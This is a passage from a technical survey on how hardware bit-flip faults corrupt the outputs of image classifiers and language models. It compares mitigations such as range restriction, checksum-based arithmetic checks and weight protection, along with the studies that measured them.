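SDC rates depended heavily on the number format. In AlexNet, an early classifier for photographs, 7.19% of faults caused an SDC in one 32-bit format and about 0.03% in another. Both were fixed-point formats, in which the binary point sits at the same place in every number. The more vulnerable format had 21 bits for the whole-number part and the other had 5, so the highest of these bits was worth about a million in the vulnerable format and 16 in the other. In floating point, only flips in the high exponent bits caused SDCs. Flips from 0 to 1 did so more often than flips from 1 to 0, because fault-free values cluster near zero and only a flip from 0 to 1 can move them far from it.

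Most faults never reached the output. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating point, about 84% disappeared before the last layer. ReLU set some of the wrong values to zero, and pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image, discarded others. Of the faults that did reach the last layer, only about 5.5% changed the top choice. But masking works best on errors that make a value smaller. An activation of 10^38 passes through ReLU unchanged, and pooling keeps it because it is larger than the values around it.

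AlexNet also averages values with their neighbours after each of its first two layers, and faults in those layers rarely changed the answer. Faults in the layers nearest the output changed it more often because they affect the scores almost directly. The most fragile of the four networks had only three convolutional layers, no averaging step and ten classes. Faults in a chip's buffers caused more silent data corruptions (SDCs) than faults in its arithmetic, because buffers hold more bits and the chip may read the same wrong value many times. For one network, Li and colleagues estimated 3.9 SDCs per billion hours from the weight buffers and 0.004 from the arithmetic latches.

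In *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) flipped many bits at once in the stored weights of six networks and measured how high the error rate could go before accuracy suffered. In every network, accuracy hardly changed until the error rate reached a threshold, then fell steeply. With all six networks in the same 16-bit fixed-point format, the highest harmless rate ranged from 4 flips per billion bits in VGG16, a large photograph classifier, to 6 per million in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

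The networks' tolerable error rates span a 1,500-fold range, mostly because the networks differ in size. VGG16 has about 135 million weights, or 2.2 billion bits, so its threshold is about 9 bit flips in the whole network. The small network has about 9.6 million bits and tolerated about 58 flips, less than seven times as many. Size presumably also explains part of the difference between layers, whose tolerable rates varied by up to 2,781 times within one network. Activations tolerated up to 50 times the error rate that weights did.

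In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied attackers who flip bits on purpose, so they looked for the worst single flip in each weight. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. They tried every bit in small networks, but only the highest exponent bit in samples of 20,000 weights from the largest ones. In 18 of the 19 classifiers they tested, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable.

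The share of vulnerable weights is close to half because of ReLU. A huge positive weight usually produces a huge positive sum, which ReLU passes on, while a huge negative weight usually produces a negative sum, which ReLU sets to zero. Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in the nineteenth network with a function that lets negative values through, and 99% of that network's weights were vulnerable.

These results sound far more alarming than the earlier ones, but they are compatible because each weight has 32 bits and usually only one of them is dangerous. Hong and colleagues estimate that flipping a random bit in VGG16's weights has about a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage. That is somewhat reassuring for random faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays, but not for attacks in which the attacker can choose the bit.

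### How range restriction works

If a few very large values cause the damage, one remedy is to cap activations. Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in AlexNet with a version capped at 6. The share of vulnerable weights fell from 47% to 2.8%, but accuracy on fault-free hardware fell from 56.5% to 39.8%, because many of AlexNet's normal activations are larger than 6. When they instead capped each layer at the largest activation they had observed in it, accuracy stayed at 56.5% and the share of vulnerable weights fell to 5.3%. The same approach reduced the vulnerable share in VGG16 from 41% to 12%.

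Range restriction starts with profiling, in which an engineer runs the fault-free network on a sample of ordinary inputs and records the smallest and largest activation in each layer. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, used a fifth of the training images for this, which took about an hour for their largest network. Their tool, Ranger, then inserts a check after each activation function and repeats it, with the same bounds, after steps such as pooling that cannot legitimately produce larger values. Without the repeated check, a fault in the pooling step would go uncaught until the next layer's check, where the limit might be a hundred times looser.

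In use, each check compares every value with its bounds and replaces any value outside them, either with the nearest bound, as Ranger does, or with zero. For example, a layer's clean activations, stored as 32-bit floating-point values, might range from 0 to 8 during profiling.

| Correct value | What happens | Value at the check | Clipped to the bound | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Highest exponent bit flips | 1.7 × 10^38 | 8 | 0 |
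| 7 | Second-highest exponent bit flips | 1.3 × 10^20 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | Lowest exponent bit flips | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | Highest exponent bit flips | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 8.4 | No fault, unusual image | 8.4 | 8 | 0 |

Neither clipping nor zeroing recovers the correct value. In the top row, clipping leaves an error of 7.5 and zeroing leaves 0.5. In the next row, the errors are 1 and 7 respectively. Zeroing gives the smaller error whenever the correct value was below half the bound, as most activations are. But it also sets the healthy 8.4 in the last row to zero, which clipping barely changes.

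The check misses the two faults that hit the value 3 because the resulting values, 6 and 0, are both normal for this layer. It tests only whether a value is possible, not whether it is correct. For a positive value below 2, only flipping the highest exponent bit can push it past 8. Flipping any other exponent bit, or any fraction bit, leaves it below 2 and inside the range. Range restriction works only if errors that stay inside the range seldom change the network's answer, and that has to be measured.

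The same bounds can also serve as an alarm, as Li and colleagues proposed in 2017. They added a 10% margin on each side and reported 92.5% recall and 90.2% precision. Recall is the share of SDC-causing faults that set off the alarm. Precision here is 1 minus the share of all injected faults that were harmless but set off the alarm, rather than the usual share of alarms that are justified. If 1% of faults are harmful, these figures imply more than ten unnecessary alarms for each justified one. These alarms occur only when there is a fault, and faults are rare, but each alarm still means rerunning the calculation. Ranger avoids the rerun by repairing the value and continuing.

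### What the experiments on range restriction found

Chen and colleagues tested Ranger on six classifiers and two networks that steer a car from camera images. They injected thousands of faults into each network, each flipping one bit in the 32-bit fixed-point result of a calculation. Ranger lowered the classifiers' average SDC rate from 14.92% to 0.44%. It did not reduce the accuracy of any of the eight networks when no faults were injected. Its checks added 0.53% to the arithmetic and about 2.4% to the running time.

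The conditions were favourable in some ways. Each network was tested on only ten images, all of which it classified correctly when no fault was injected. The campaign left out the last layer, where clipping had not helped, on the grounds that it is tiny and can be duplicated with little overhead. It also assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so the weights were never corrupted.

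Small errors matter more in steering networks than in classifiers, where only the ranking of the scores affects the result. Averaged over four thresholds for a harmful error, from 15 to 120 degrees, Ranger reduced the SDC rate from 24.98% to 0.49% in one steering network but only from 20.42% to 7.35% in the other. The second network computed its angle with a function that turns small input errors into large output errors. Chen and colleagues retrained it without that function and then tried a tighter bound, which clipped the top 0.1% of the activations seen in profiling. The share of faults that caused errors above 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%.

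The tighter bound raised the average steering error on healthy hardware only from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, which the paper describes as a marginal loss of accuracy. But the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, rose by 41%. The tighter bound must therefore have made some steering errors on healthy hardware much larger, and large errors are the ones that matter for safety.

Unprotected SDC rates differ so much between studies that a reduction factor from one cannot be applied to another. The retrospective *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) lists rates of about 0.1% to 1.6% from several campaigns on image networks. These are far below Ranger's unprotected average of 14.92%, even though some of the networks are the same. The list includes one object detector, from a driving system,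 but gives its rate only as "very low".

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Geissler and colleagues, tested corrupted weights as well as corrupted activations. The study ran three ImageNet classifiers in 32-bit floating point on 1,000 images. Each corrupted weight stayed in place for all 1,000 images, while each image got its own activation fault. The activation bounds came from 143,000 training images, and no clean test image produced activations outside them.

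The study first checked whether faults that changed a correct answer also pushed at least one activation outside the range. In these networks, with one flip anywhere in the 32 bits, at least 98.9% of them did.

It then compared ways of repairing the values, this time injecting faults only into sign and exponent bits. Ten simultaneous weight faults made the unprotected networks misclassify at least half the images. Setting out-of-range values to zero reduced this to about 1% or less. Clipping them to the bound was much less effective, especially in AlexNet and VGG16, probably because one faulty weight in a convolutional layer can push an entire map of activations out of range. Clipping turns that map into a block of maximum values, a strong signal for a feature that isn't there, while zeroing removes it. For faults in single activations, zeroing still worked best, but clipping was nearly as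 effective except in AlexNet.

Chen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion from a small test on VGG16, in which three of five images were still misclassified after zeroing, but five images are too few to outweigh the later experiment. Zeroing is still safe only if healthy values stay within the bounds, as they did in the later study, so a tester should check that they do before choosing it.

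The 1% figure for weight faults comes from only about 500 independent trials, because the study reused each set of faults on all 1,000 images. That is enough to show a drop from 50% to 1%, but not to establish a residual rate of 1 in 10,000.

To study which errors are dangerous, Geissler and colleagues also retrained one of the networks on traffic-camera images. They counted an error as critical if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, for example by labelling a pedestrian as a car or as background. Activation faults most often produced the label "background", which means the object is missed. Up to 78% of the SDCs from activation faults were critical, compared with at most 41% of those from weight faults. Range restriction reduced critical errors at least in proportion to other errors.

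### Comparing it with other protections

Range restriction protects all layers in the same way, while other methods focus protection where the network is most sensitive. Selective duplication uses fault injection to find the most vulnerable parts of a network, then computes those parts twice and compares the results. *Accurate Neuron Resilience Prediction for a Flexible Reliability Management in Neural Network* describes a way to predict which neurons are sensitive and protect them accordingly. In hardware, Li and colleagues calculated that strengthening latches according to how much harm faults in their bits can do would cut the SDC rate from latch faults a hundredfold and increase latch area by 20% to 25%.

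Chen and colleagues put the coverage of selective duplication at about 60% for 30% extra computation, and that of Ranger at 97% for 0.53%. These figures come from different experiments, with different networks and faults, so they don't establish that Ranger makes duplication unnecessary. In the parts of the network it covers, duplication can also catch errors that Ranger misses because the wrong value is still within the normal range, such as a 3 that becomes a 6.

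Another approach changes the network itself. A median filter replaces each activation with the middle value of a small group, so that a single extreme value has little effect. Fault-aware training teaches the network to lose less accuracy when a fault occurs. One such method, Swap ReLU6, moves the activation function ahead of the normalisation step, limits its output to 6 and then retrains the network briefly. This is meant to stop a large error before normalisation can spread it.

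*Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (2025), from the Politecnico di Torino, applied the same tests to these methods. It covers five small image classifiers and five protections: Ranger, the median filter, Swap ReLU6, triple computation with a vote, and Adaptive Clipper, which retrains the network with bounded activation functions. One campaign flipped single bits in the weights, testing 17,630 to 112,760 faults per network. Triple computation masked all of these faults but required three times the computation. The critical SDC rates for the other methods on two of the networks were as follows.

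| Protection | LeNet5 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31% | 9.87% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 0.85% | 8.87% |
| Ranger | 0.97% | 8.68% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 1.84% | 3.52% |
| Median filter | 1.60% | 1.06% |

The ranking of the mitigations nearly reverses between the columns. On ResNet18, the median filter preserved the most accuracy under faults, but it lowered accuracy on healthy hardware by 9.72%, so every fault-free run loses about as much accuracy as the filter saves on a run with a fault. Three of the five networks never reached acceptable accuracy with the filter. Swap ReLU6 lowered ResNet18's accuracy on healthy hardware by almost nine points, and one of the five networks could not be trained successfully with it.

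On SqueezeNet, none of the methods the study reports made much difference to the critical SDC rate, which was 11.13% without protection and 11.01% with the best method. On MobileNetV2, Ranger and Adaptive Clipper changed almost nothing because the original network already limits its activations to 6.

Range restriction did better when measured by accuracy than by the number of changed answers. With flips in the highest exponent bit, Ranger raised LeNet5's accuracy from 59.7% to 87.1% and ResNet18's from 53.0% to 65.5%. The two range-restriction methods beat the rest on accuracy in four of the five networks, and they added an estimated 7.5% more computation at most. The study's headline figure of 58% is the increase in masked faults for only one method, Adaptive Clipper, on the simplest network, LeNet5.

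The second campaign simulated a defective arithmetic unit in a GPU, which corrupts many activations in the same block of a calculation. Range restriction again helped four of the five networks at the highest error rate. MnasNet, a network designed for phones, did slightly worse with Ranger than with no protection. Swap ReLU6 had cut ResNet18's critical SDCs by almost two-thirds in the weight campaign, but in this one it gave ResNet18 lower average accuracy than no protection did.

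Ranger's modest effect on ResNet18's critical SDCs is hard to reconcile with its 34-fold reduction in the original experiments. This may be partly because Ranger uses clipping, which Geissler and colleagues found to be weak against weight faults, and the original tests had no weight faults. The Torino researchers also counted any change from the clean prediction, while Geissler and colleagues counted only images that the network had classified correctly. These differences may not account for the whole gap. For an engineer, the sensible course is to start with range restriction, because it adds little computation and usually helps, and then to measure its effect on the actual network with both weight and activation faults.

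### Hardware, multiple faults and unfamiliar images

Software injection lets a tester repeat the same fault with and without a mitigation. It was also fast enough for Hong and colleagues to inject a fault into every bit of every weight in eight small networks.

Software fault injection can match real hardware reasonably well for simple memory faults. Reagen and colleagues compared their simulation with a chip whose memory voltage they lowered until bits began to fail, and the classification errors differed by 12% on average. The test used a three-layer network that classified handwritten digits, with errors only in its weights. Flipping bits in weights and activations doesn't simulate faults that send data to the wrong address or disturb the chip's control logic, and tests closer to the hardware can change which mitigation performs best.

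Chen and colleagues tested two to five simultaneous bit flips rather than the usual one, and Ranger still reduced the classifiers' average SDC rate from 47.55% to 0.87%. But they placed the flips independently at random, whereas a defective arithmetic unit makes related errors in neighbouring values, many of which may be within the allowed range. Such errors especially affect the median filter, because it relies on the neighbouring values being correct.

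The choice of test images is the easiest limitation to overlook. In Chen and colleagues' tests on VGG16, fault-free activations exceeded their bounds for only 5 of 50,000 images, but those images came from the same collection as the ones used to set the bounds. Fog, glare or an object the network has never seen could produce large activations much more often, and the restriction would then alter correct values on inputs the network already handles poorly. An engineer can test for this without injecting faults by running the network on unusual images with the restriction on and off, and counting the answers that change.

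## Software experiments on language models answering prompts

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value (KV) cache. It then scores all possible next tokens, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An image classifier needs one pass per image, but a long answer takes hundreds of passes, each of which relies on tokens and cached values from earlier ones. An early error can therefore corrupt later steps even if the hardware works correctly afterwards. In one experiment, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second step of a maths solution, and the model carried the minus sign through to a wrong final answer.

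The result is also harder to judge than a classifier's, because a language model can give the same correct answer in many different words. With a classifier, it is enough to check whether it picks the same class as in the clean run.

Faults in stored weights spread differently from faults in a single computation. At each layer, the activations form a table with one row per token and one column per feature. A wrong weight corrupts the same column in every row. The next layer mixes the columns, so the error spreads to the whole table. The weight also stays wrong for every later token. A fault in one computation corrupts a single cell. The next layer spreads the error across that token's row, and the error reaches other tokens only through attention, which combines information from different tokens.

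### What a single fault does

In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) injected more than 13 million faults, one per run. Most went into three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon3. The nine datasets covered multiple-choice questions, maths problems, translation, summarisation and questions about a passage. Each fault flipped one or two bits in a computed value, or two bits in a stored weight. Single flips in weights were left out because ECC corrects them. The common form of ECC also detects double flips, so these weight faults would become DUEs on a system that stops at an uncorrectable error. The results for weights therefore apply to hardware that lacks this protection or continues after the error.

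Performance fell by 2.28% on average, relative to runs without faults. The largest drop was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5 with weight faults on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Weight faults reduced performance more on average than computation faults. Performance fell by 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks, 3.2% on tasks that require written answers, and 3.85% on GSM8K.

Multiple-choice accuracy looks steadier partly because the tester only checks which option the model scores highest. The model writes no text, so distorted text can't show up. When Sun and colleagues examined the written GSM8K solutions, they found two kinds of wrong answer. Some were distorted, with repeated or meaningless tokens. Weight faults caused this in 13.28% of outputs and computation faults in about 1%. Others read normally but contained wrong information, which is more dangerous because a reader may not notice. Flips in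 fraction bits never produced distorted text, so any harm they do comes from these subtler errors. The study probably overstates how often faults cause subtle errors, because it compares each answer with the reference answer instead of the fault-free run and so includes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

Faults do the most harm on maths problems, because a wrong intermediate result carries over into later steps. Writing out the steps still helps, as faults did more harm when the models gave only the final number than when they reasoned first. Computation faults during the reasoning barely changed the final answer, because the models often recovered from a wrong token. The comparison is slightly biased towards reasoning, since those faults never hit the computation of the final answer.

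The number format strongly affected robustness. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768 in FP16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits, but 1.7 × 10^38 in BF16. FP16 was the most robust of the three floating-point formats tested and BF16 the least. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 4-bit or 8-bit integer weights kept nearly all their performance under double flips. Model size made no clear difference between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. This may not hold for the largest commercial models, whose weights were not available to the researchers.

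### Where faults do the most harm

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) used the tool LLMFI to choose the exact place and stage of each fault. They flipped one bit per run in three FP16 models (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B) on thirteen tasks covering reasoning, multilingual questions, maths and programming. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and HumanEval (programming problems).

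| Stage of the fault | BoolQ, computation | BoolQ, weight | HumanEval, computation | HumanEval, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.71 | 83.71 | 42.43 | 42.43 |
| Prefill | 82.81 | 82.05 | 40.18 | 38.23 |
| First token | 79.47 | 83.12 | 38.48 | 37.43 |
| A later token | 83.71 | 83.71 | 41.99 | 41.85 |

In BoolQ the first token is the answer, so later faults can't affect the score. The small losses in the last row for HumanEval are also misleading, because the model could write up to 512 tokens and many faults occurred after it had finished a short program. When Huang, Di and Li injected faults at regular intervals through the solution to one maths problem, most positions made almost no difference, but two reduced accuracy by up to 10%. They suggest such positions hold the numbers or logical turns that the rest of the solution depends on.

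Flipping the highest exponent bit again did the most damage, reducing Phi's accuracy on BoolQ to 62.79%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%. The most fragile component was the down projection, the step in each of a model's blocks that narrows every token's list of features after an earlier step has widened it. Faults in the last block's down projection reduced BoolQ accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model.

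Huang, Di and Li think that narrowing concentrates the error. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, offer a different explanation. They found the same weakness in both the down projection and attention's output projection, which doesn't narrow anything. Both feed into normalisation, which rescales a token's features by their average and spread. In one example, a single error raised the spread from 2.83 to 6.30, so normalisation shrank the token's other features to less than half their proper size. This explanation fits more of the evidence. It also qualifies Sun and colleagues' view that normalisation contains errors, because normalisation limits the size of an extreme value but also shrinks the healthy values around it.

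Huang, Di and Li found the last three or four blocks slightly more fragile, while Xie and colleagues found the earlier ones more fragile. The first group flipped one bit while the model computed its first token, and the second flipped many bits throughout a block, so the results may not conflict. Even so, an engineer can't safely rely on either result to justify protecting only one end of the network.

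Huang, Di and Li also tested four inexpensive protections:

| Protection | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do the down projection in 8-bit integers | Phi's BoolQ accuracy under fault rises from 79.35% to 81.74% | Clean accuracy falls from 84.00% to 82.93% |
| Use checksums only on multiplications that don't widen the feature list | Recovers 80% to 90% of lost accuracy | Covers about 31% of the multiplication work |
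| Compute the first token twice and compare | Detects 82.2% of harmful computation faults | First token takes 3.37% longer |
| Put more worked examples in the prompt | Phi's accuracy under fault on ARC, a science test, rises from 78.46% to 81.76% | Longer prompts |

The integer method gains 2.39 points when there is a fault and loses 1.07 when there isn't. It would break even only if about 31% of runs had a fault in the first-token computation, so as tested it isn't worth using. Computing the first token twice takes little extra computation, but it can't catch a corrupted weight, because both computations use the same wrong number. It also missed cases in which a fault had already damaged the KV cache. The selective checksums look the most promising, but their overhead was estimated from the amount of arithmetic, and they also need extra memory traffic.

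### Range restriction needs new limits

Range restriction worked well on many image classifiers but is much less effective on language models. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared their own method, also called FT2, with Ranger and two later methods designed for image transformers. Average SDC rates were 2.83% with Ranger, 2.61% with Global Clipper, 0.81% with MaxiMals and 0.25% with FT2. The researchers had to rebuild the competing methods, so small differences between those methods may not be reliable.

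Ranger fails mainly because it checks values only after activation functions. In a language model, several important layers pass their results on without one, so an enormous value can reach the next layer unchecked. Sun, Zhu and colleagues tested which layers matter by protecting every type of layer but one and injecting faults throughout the model. On the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, leaving an unimportant layer type unprotected gave an SDC rate of at most 0.38%, while leaving an important one unprotected gave 0.75% to 1.82%. They concluded from the results that a layer should be protected if no scaling step or activation function comes between it and the next layer of weighted sums.

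Ranger also needs profiling data, and the developer of a language model may not have the training data or know what users will ask. Profiling took between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on one GPU. Limits profiled on the wrong kind of text can themselves cause wrong answers. In a test without faults, OPT-6.7B lost between 1.09% and 1.81% of its correct answers when the limits came from other datasets. The risk is real, but the exact figures are doubtful because the test used 50 questions and a single lost answer would be 2%.

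FT2 sets its limits during each request. While the model processes the prompt and produces the first token, FT2 records the smallest and largest values in each protected layer. It doubles these values and uses them as limits for all later tokens. If a layer's values range from −3 to 5, the limits become −6 and 10. If a fault then turns 0.0167 into 1,096, FT2 reduces the value to 10, which is still wrong but far less harmful. Doubling is important because later tokens can produce larger values even without a fault. On Qwen2-7B, limits that weren't doubled gave a higher SDC rate than no protection.

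FT2 clips out-of-range values to the limit, although setting them to zero had worked better in Geissler and colleagues' tests on image classifiers. Some layers of a language model have healthy values in the thousands, and replacing one of those with zero would introduce a large error. FT2 does set "not a number" values to zero. This usually does little harm, because each block adds its result to its input, and the input still carries most of the information.

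Across seven models and three datasets, FT2 reduced SDCs by 92.92% on average and added 3.42% to the running time, with a worst case of 8.91%. Each fault flipped one bit, two bits or one exponent bit in a single computed value. The study assumed that ECC protects memory, so it injected no faults into weights. A faulty weight would already be present when FT2 sets its limits. If it produces enormous values during the first token, FT2 will record them as normal and allow values twice as large. The 92.92% figure therefore doesn't cover the weight faults that Sun and colleagues found most damaging.

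The test questions were also relatively easy. For each dataset, the study used 50 questions that every model tested on that dataset answered correctly without faults. On harder questions, the right answer may have a smaller lead over the alternatives, so the errors that FT2 leaves behind could change the model's answer more often.

Huang, Di and Li consider the first token fragile, but FT2 leaves it without range limits. In FT2's tests, the first token was often an unimportant word such as "the", and the model could still reach the right answer, whereas in BoolQ the first token was the whole answer. Producing the first token also takes less than 9% of the running time, so few random faults will occur then. Leaving it without limits is therefore acceptable for long answers but not for one-word decisions. A system that asks a model to reply "safe" or "unsafe" would get almost no protection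 from FT2, because the reply is nearly over before the limits apply.

### Checking the arithmetic

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) checks a matrix multiplication by comparing totals, so it doesn't need to know which values are normal. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by B gives the column totals that the product AB should have.

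| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First row of the product | 19 | 22 |
| Second row of the product | 43 | 50 |
| Total of each column | 62 | 72 |
| Expected total, from (4, 6) × B | 62 | 72 |

If a bit flip changes 50 to 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, which reveals the fault. A similar check on the rows would show that the error is in the second row, and the computer could subtract 8 to correct it. For large matrices, the check takes far less arithmetic than the multiplication itself. The check misses errors that cancel out within a column, and it can't detect a weight in B that was already wrong, because both calculations would use the same wrong value.

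The check needs a tolerance for floating-point rounding, but the standard formula gives no valid value for BF16 matrices of the size common in language models. *Calibrating the Checksum* derives its tolerance from about 80 million measurements on healthy hardware, aiming for one false alarm per million multiplications. With that tolerance, the check caught 304 of 400 exponent flips, or 76%, short of the 90% target set in advance. It caught none of 600 flips in the lowest fraction bits. The analysis code initially treated an infinite difference as no alarm, which lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points in some conditions. The same error in a real safeguard would let the most obvious faults through.

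Ordinary ABFT triggers a recovery, usually a repeat of the calculation, after any error it detects, even if the model would have given the same answer. ReaLM repeats the calculation only if the errors look harmful, meaning that too many of them exceed a threshold size. It estimates their sizes from the mismatched totals, which have no rounding differences because ReaLM uses integer arithmetic.

The size and number of errors both matter, because 1,000 errors of 1 and one error of 1,000 can produce the same total mismatch. In the more robust components, Xie and colleagues found that a few large errors or many small ones did little harm, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did a lot. Components followed by normalisation failed after a few large errors.

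ReaLM's main purpose is to save energy. Lower voltage uses less power but causes timing errors, which the simulations modelled as flips in the high bits of the results. For one attention component of OPT-1.3B, lowering the voltage from the normal 0.9 to 0.72 raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM. ReaLM also used 23% less energy than the best earlier method. But Xie and colleagues had chosen ReaLM's thresholds to allow an increase of 0.3, so the 0.29 mainly shows that the tuning worked. In the fragile components, the energy saving was only about 3%, because ReaLM could ignore few errors there.

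*The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) describes the same approach and starts by setting an acceptable loss for each task. Setting the loss first is sensible, but thresholds tuned for one task may be unsafe for another. An average accuracy loss of 0.5% could be acceptable for trivia questions, but not if all the lost answers were warnings about drug interactions.

A check based on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality needs even less computation. A weighted sum can't exceed the length of the input vector times the length of the weight vector, so any larger result must be wrong. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that this check detected faults about as well as a recent form of ABFT in the ordinary layers tested, with much less overhead. ABFT remained better for routers, the small components that determine which parts of some models process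 each token.

### Protecting what is stored

Faults in stored data need other defences. In *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 and BERT, two small, older models, by flipping bits in 0.1% to 10% of the values. Flips in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, did the most damage because every later layer depends on it. In GPT-2, 99.9988% of the weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their highest exponent bit is 0. The paper's defence, FlipGuard, clips the few larger weights during training and then forces that bit to 0 whenever the model runs. It also retrains the model with injected flips, penalising any difference between the faulty and the clean output.

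With bit flips in 1% of values, FlipGuard reduced BERT's accuracy loss on film reviews by 9.27% on average. It improved GPT-2's perplexity by an average of 36.35 points. Forcing the bit to 0 is attractive even without the retraining, because it adds almost no overhead and removes the worst kind of weight fault. It doesn't help with computed values, which can legitimately be larger than 2.

These fault rates are far higher than the single flips in the other studies. Flipping a bit in 1% of GPT-2's 124 million weights means 1.2 million flips, and about 39,000 of them would hit the highest exponent bit if the choice were random among 32 bits. Yet Chen, Tan and colleagues report that unprotected GPT-2 still classified 75.61% of reviews correctly with 1% flips during use. That is hard to reconcile with *SANAI* (2026), in which unprotected language models collapsed at every error rate tested. *SANAI*'s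 method hides error-correcting information in the weights. With 8% of bits flipped, three protected models with 7 to 13 billion weights kept the same perplexity to two decimals, but the two smallest models got much worse.

The KV cache is another target, because it grows with the length of the text. Random flips in it lowered the three LLMFI models' accuracy on ARC by less than one percentage point on average, but the effect varied widely. Phi's accuracy was 73.33% with flips in the ninth layer of its cache and 82.50% with flips in the eighth. Some servers share cached text between requests, so one flip can affect several users. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes a checksum for each shared block, but it misses flips that occur between the check and the GPU's next read. The maintainers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, declined the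 patch because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

### How the measure of harm changes the verdict

In one of FT2's examples, the fault-free answer to a question is "Victoria has about 63,519 full-time teachers." One fault changes it to "The number of full-time teachers in Victoria is 63,519", and another to "The number is 1548." FT2's tests count only the second change as an SDC, whereas Chai and colleagues would count both because they include any changed token.

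This choice can reverse the ranking of two mitigations. Range restriction replaces an enormous value with a moderate one that is still wrong, so the wording may change even if the answer survives. ABFT with a repeated calculation restores the original text whenever it detects the fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester injects the same 1,000 faults three times:

| | Text changed | Answer wrong |
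|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 200 | 40 |
| Range restriction | 180 | 5 |
| ABFT with repeated calculation | 50 | 10 |

Range restriction removes 10% of the harm when outputs are judged by exact text and 87.5% when they are judged by the answer. ABFT removes 75% by either measure. ReaLM would do badly on exact text because it deliberately lets small errors through.

Task scores can make faults look trivial. Sun and colleagues injected faults only into the router of a translation model and reported that about 37% of runs had both a changed routing decision and at least one changed token. The BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference, fell by only 2.1%. Many of the changes were presumably harmless, but BLEU doesn't distinguish them from serious errors. For example, changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a long paragraph would hardly affect the score.

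Faults can also turn wrong answers into right ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose under computation faults. Stable accuracy may therefore hide many changed answers, so a tester needs to compare each answer with the one the model gives to the same prompt without faults. The figures reported for LLMFI's selective checksums and FT2 don't show which method is better, because the checksums' 80% to 90% is a share of lost accuracy, while FT2's 92.92% is a reduction in wrong answers to questions that the models had answered correctly.

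Perplexity is quick to compute, but it measures how well the model predicts an existing text. The model doesn't continue from its own mistakes, so perplexity misses errors that build up over a long answer. Exact comparison can show differences even without a fault, because recomputing a cached block can change some bits. The shared-cache study used 210 runs without injection to confirm that this explained its remaining differences.

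FT2 leaves out translation and summarisation because a program can't easily tell whether a reworded text is still correct. Many real uses of language models have the same problem. To test whether a mitigation keeps medical summaries safe, a tester has to decide beforehand which errors count, such as a changed dose or a missing allergy, and check every output for them.

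## Whether tests closer to the hardware give the same answer

Nearly all the experiments so far put the fault directly into one of the network's numbers. A physical fault begins in a circuit and passes through machine instructions before it reaches a weight or an activation. On the way it may crash the program, send a correct number to the wrong place or corrupt thousands of numbers instead of one. A mitigation that does well in software tests may therefore do badly on a faulty chip.

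### How testers reach the lower levels, and what it costs

For instruction-level injection, NVBitFI lists the instructions that the program executes on the GPU, picks one and adds a little code that flips a bit in one of its registers (small, fast stores for the values in use). A modified version can imitate a permanent defect by forcing the same bit to 0 or 1 whenever a chosen thread uses the register. (A GPU splits its work among thousands of threads that run in parallel.)

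NVBitFI slows programs down considerably. Chai and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU hours to test six language models, the largest with 3.2 billion weights. Summarising one passage took trillions of instructions, so they tested one passage or question per task instead of whole datasets.

Circuit-level simulation can also place faults in parts that instructions never access directly, such as the scheduler that assigns threads to processors. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* estimates that one such evaluation of a matrix multiplication would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years. A common compromise is to simulate the circuit only on small programs, record the resulting patterns of wrong values, and inject those patterns at the instruction level.

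A neutron beam hits the whole chip, including internal buffers that no injection tool can reach. But testers need time at one of a few facilities, and they see only the final output, not how the error spread through the chip. Electromagnetic pulses from a small coil above the chip are several orders of magnitude cheaper, according to *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, and the tester can choose where to aim them. Because pulses and neutrons disturb a chip differently, pulse tests show how a device responds to a disturbance but don't predict how often it will fail in service.

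### Crashes and wrong addresses

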